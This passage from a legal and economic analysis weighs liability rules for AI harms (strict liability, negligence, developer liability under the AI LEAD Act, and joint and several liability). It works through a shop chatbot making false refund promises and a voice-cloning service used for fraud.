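Suppose the shop's chatbot, which earns no money directly, answers 100,000 refund questions a year, makes a false promise in one of every 1,000 answers, and costs each misled customer £60. The total harm is £6,000 a year. If the shop has to honour every promise, it has a reason to spend up to £6,000 a year on preventing false ones. If only one misled customer in ten complains, the shop pays £600 and its customers lose the other £5,400. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, which for a chain with sales of £50 million is £5 million, more than 800 times the harm. Fear of such a fine could lead the chain to drop a chatbot that mostly helps people. Setting up a test programme as thorough as F1 would cost at least £27,100 by Ofcom's estimate, more than four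 times the harm it could prevent in a year. The shop should honour its chatbot's promises without waiting for complaints, and the regulator should save fines for businesses that ignore repeated errors.

The voice service earns very little from a customer who may do great damage. The r/F threshold for blocking ads also applies here, where r is the customer's payment and F is the expected cost of serving a fraudster. Dataconomy reported that ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom voice, so r is $5. The other figures in the table are invented, except the last maximum, which comes from the NO FAKES Act. No American law currently makes the service pay on these terms.

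| What the service must pay | Chance that it has to pay | F | It refuses customers above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its $5 fee | 1 in 50 | $0.10 | Never refuses |
| Luis's $8,000 loss | 1 in 50 | $160 | 3.1% |
| Luis's $8,000 loss | 1 in 2 | $4,000 | 0.13% |
| $750,000 | 1 in 50 | $15,000 | 0.03% |

Suppose 0.1% of new customers plan a fraud. If the service only has to give up its fee, it has no financial reason to refuse anyone. If it has to cover Luis's loss one time in 50, it still accepts people it knows nothing about, but refuses a customer whose "safe account" script raises the chance of fraud to 20%. With the $750,000 penalty, even a customer it knows nothing about is too risky. The service would have to check everyone or stop cloning voices, as Craigslist stopped running personal ads.

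The low price also limits which checks the service can afford. A $20 identity check costs more than a $5 sale brings in, but an automatic consent statement costs almost nothing. If customers typically pay $5 a month and stay for a year, r is $60. With F at $160, a perfect $20 check pays for itself on customers whose chance of fraud is between 20% and 67%. The service would do better to accept customers below that range unchecked and refuse those above it.

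A fine based on total turnover could be very large for Meta but would be small for the voice service. If the service's sales are $2 million a year, a 6% fine is $120,000, which equals the losses of only 15 people like Luis. The penalty should depend on the harm instead, and the service may need insurance to pay it.

### Objections to the comparison

The deployer's own system writes the output, so there may be no outside author to blame. That removes the case for making the shop screen its customers, but it strengthens the case for making the shop pay, because a platform can at least say that a criminal deceived it too. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts an AI agent with a model that drafts an email, which the user reads before deciding whether to send it. Nobody at the shop reads the chatbot's answer before Maya does, so only the shop could have prevented the mistake. But a mistake calls for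 milder treatment than fraud, with compensation first and fines only for neglect.

The voice service does have someone else to blame, and it can argue that it only sells a tool. The FTC accepted a version of this argument in December 2025, when it cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing assistant that could produce fake customer reviews. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC warned that its earlier reasoning would also condemn anyone who makes pencils or paper. It recognised that a supplier can be liable if it provides the deceptive material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to deceive.

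The comparison with pencils is weaker for voice cloning because a pencil maker never sees what its customers write, while the service has the customer's account, the uploaded voice and often the script. After the bank's complaint, the service has reason to know what the customer is doing. The FTC's test therefore supports a duty to act on notice but offers little support for a duty to check customers beforehand. The FTC's complaint against Rytr failed partly because the agency never alleged that the company knew or should have known that anyone used the reviews to deceive, although some users had generated thousands of them.

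In February 2024 the FTC proposed a similar test, asking for comments on making it unlawful for a company, such as an AI platform, to provide services that it knows or has reason to know people are using for harmful impersonation. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wanted to "align responsibility with capability and control", as quoted in WilmerHale's *FTC Proposes Rule to Make Impersonating Government Entities and Businesses Unlawful* (2024). The FTC left this provision out of its final rule to analyze it further, according to Legal Dive. Consumer Reports (2025) later petitioned the FTC to ban the impersonation of individuals and hold companies accountable when they knowingly facilitate fraud. The agency still pursues other businesses that help scammers. Mufarrige (2026), the head of its consumer protection bureau, cited the payment company Paddle, which agreed to pay $5 million over allegations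 that it had facilitated deceptive tech-support schemes.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for the opposite approach, in which developers of advanced models would be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse if they joined a private scheme of safety standards. The protection could be complete, or it could be a presumption of reasonable care that a claimant could try to disprove. Consumer protection statutes would still apply. The presumption is reasonable if the standards include the checks Luis needed, because the service would then have a reason to make them. Complete protection would remove that reason once the company joined.

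Because chatbot conversations are private, outsiders can't search them as they search an ad library. But chatbots are easier to inspect than targeted advertising in one respect, since anyone can question them. A consumer group could ask every large retailer's chatbot the same 200 questions about returns and publish the results. This wouldn't work for Luis's phone call, which only he heard. Consumer Reports recommends watermarking AI-generated audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). If the watermark survived a phone line, a bank with a recording of the call could trace the clone to the service that made it.

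Many deployers are small and can't inspect the model they rent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies don't publish everything about how they manage risks. But the clothes shop doesn't need to understand the model to see that "90 days" is wrong. It can test the answers, restrict them or change supplier. Lawmakers can exempt small businesses from formal testing and reporting, just as Britain and Taiwan limit their rules to large platforms. They don't need to exempt them from honouring promises, because a shop with few customers makes few false promises.

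The distinction between paid ads and user posts doesn't carry over to AI, because payment doesn't distinguish risky uses from safe ones. Maya pays nothing to use the chatbot. Four of the voice services that Consumer Reports tested made custom clones for free, and someone narrating an audiobook pays the same $5 as a fraudster. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) has documented how general-purpose generative AI products help people create scam content. Lawmakers would have to define the duties by what the system can do, such as copying a real person's voice or making promises on behalf of a business. That is harder than asking whether someone bought an ad, because a narrow definition will miss some risks and a wide one will require checks on harmless tools.

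Finally, a fraudster can avoid all these checks by downloading an open-weight voice model and running it on his own computer. Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, told Claburn of The Register that open-source cloning software complicates matters but that it was still worth pressing American companies to do better. Taiwan's results offer some support, because total fraud losses fell even though some scammers moved to unpaid posts. But a fraudster who leaves Facebook loses its audience, while one who leaves a voice service loses only convenience, so the comparison with Taiwan may be too optimistic. No published figures show how many would switch. The objection doesn't apply to the shop, because fixing its chatbot doesn't cause false refund promises to appear elsewhere.

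### Strict liability and negligence

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems. The victim would claim from a single operator, the business that controls the system and profits from it, without having to work out which company's part had failed. The operator could then recover money from the developer or anyone else who contributed.

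The idea comes from a resolution the European Parliament adopted in 2020, which also called for compulsory insurance for high-risk systems. Compensation would be up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. Such a system works better than the ad model when some harm will happen despite good care and a victim can't afford to bear it, for instance when software controls a medical device.

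Strict liability may do less to prevent harm than to compensate victims. Bertolini finds no evidence that product liability has made companies invest more in safety, and gives more credit to safety regulation and reputation. If he is right, victims would need strict liability for compensation, but governments would still need rules on testing.

His proposal wouldn't cover Maya, because customer service isn't a high-risk use. He opposes a separate, milder rule for all other AI because the category is broad enough to include a smart toothbrush and courts would disagree about its limits. But Maya needs only a narrow rule requiring a shop to honour what its chatbot promises a customer who reasonably believes it. That would spare her from proving carelessness, which Moffatt had to do.

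A negligence standard, which requires only reasonable care, works better than a list of duties when uses vary too much for a regulator to foresee them. A court can consider whether a museum's chatbot needed the same testing as a pharmacy's. But the victim has to find out what happened inside the business, which is rarely worthwhile when the loss is a £60 coat.

The Parliament's 2020 resolution dealt with this problem by presuming that the operator of an ordinary AI system was at fault. The operator could avoid liability by proving that it had chosen a suitable system and had monitored and maintained it properly, much as a Brazilian platform can prove its diligence over a scam ad. The operator would also have had to pay when someone interfered with the system and the victim could not find that person or get money from them. If a court treated the fraudulent customer as someone who interfered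 with the system, the voice service would owe Luis his $8,000. That reading seems strained, because the customer used the service as it was sold.

### Liability for the developer

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would put most of the liability on developers. People could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken guarantees or unreasonably dangerous defects, with strict liability for the defects. The bill would cover financial loss, unlike the EU's Product Liability Directive.

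A deployer would be liable in its own right only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise the court would have to release the deployer, as long as the developer was taking part in the case and could pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could later seek reimbursement. A developer couldn't use its contract with a deployer to escape liability.

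Suppose Maya had bought her coat in the United States. Customer support is presumably a use the developer intended, so the court would release the shop. To recover the price of the coat, Maya would have to prove that a large AI company had designed its model badly, even though the shop wrote the chatbot's instructions and could have corrected them in minutes. She might still have a claim against the shop under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

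The bill suits Luis better in one respect, because it covers dangerous defects when someone misuses a system in a reasonably foreseeable way, and impersonation is the obvious misuse of voice cloning. But if the voice service had only rented the model, the court would release it too, even though it took the fraudster's money and could have checked him. The bill's chances look poor. ModernAction's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, shows it in the Judiciary Committee with no vote scheduled, and it lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

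Developer liability works better than the scam-ad approach when a flaw in the AI model reaches hundreds of deployers who couldn't have found it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues for shifting more liability to developers as models become more autonomous and as developers come to know much more about them than operators do. However, developers may pass the cost of liability on to deployers, which they can easily do through higher fees in the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026). Liability gives everyone a direct reason to invest in safety, but it also cuts profits, leaving less money to invest. Which effect is larger depends on the costs of accidents and safety measures.

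### Sharing liability between developer and deployer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the standard accident-law principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can reduce it and one of them faces no liability, that party will probably do too little. This is a good argument against both the AI LEAD Act's release of deployers and making only deployers pay. The paper also claims that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated this liability, which overlooks Colorado's new law on sharing fault in discrimination cases.

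*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* proposes joint liability when a system keeps changing in response to its users. It would make the deployer liable for ordinary attacks, so a car park operator would bear the loss if a driver got in with a fake number plate.

Joint and several liability means that a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the parties at fault, who then settle the shares among themselves. If a court finds the voice service and the developer of its model equally responsible for Luis's $8,000 loss, and the service is bankrupt, Luis can collect the full amount from the developer, rather than the $4,000 he would get if each party owed only its own share.

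Based on an experiment with mock jurors, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) recommends this rule for cases where careless deployers and users of generative AI together cause a single harm. The results suggest that jurors are unlikely to invent fault by an innocent company so that the victim gets paid, which is one worry about the rule. The rule would not have helped in 24% of the records, where the blame shifted only to the victim. It could also be expensive for small developers and deployers, which might have to pay a larger company's share.

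Bertolini doubts that joint and several liability solves the underlying problem, because with so many companies and human users involved, nobody may know what caused the harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from Superfund, the US pollution-cleanup law. Each company in the supply chain would owe a share unless it could prove that it owed less. A company that removed a model's safeguards would take on some of the original developer's liability. The paper also cites the US vaccine injury fund, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury.

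Shared liability works better than the ad model when both companies could have prevented the harm and one of them may be unable to pay. The developer of the voice model could build a consent check into it, and the service could refuse suspicious customers. If only the service were liable, the developer would have little reason to build the check, and every service renting the model would need its own. Maya's claim is too small to justify a dispute over how much each company owes, so she should be able to collect from the shop and leave it to recover the money from the developer.
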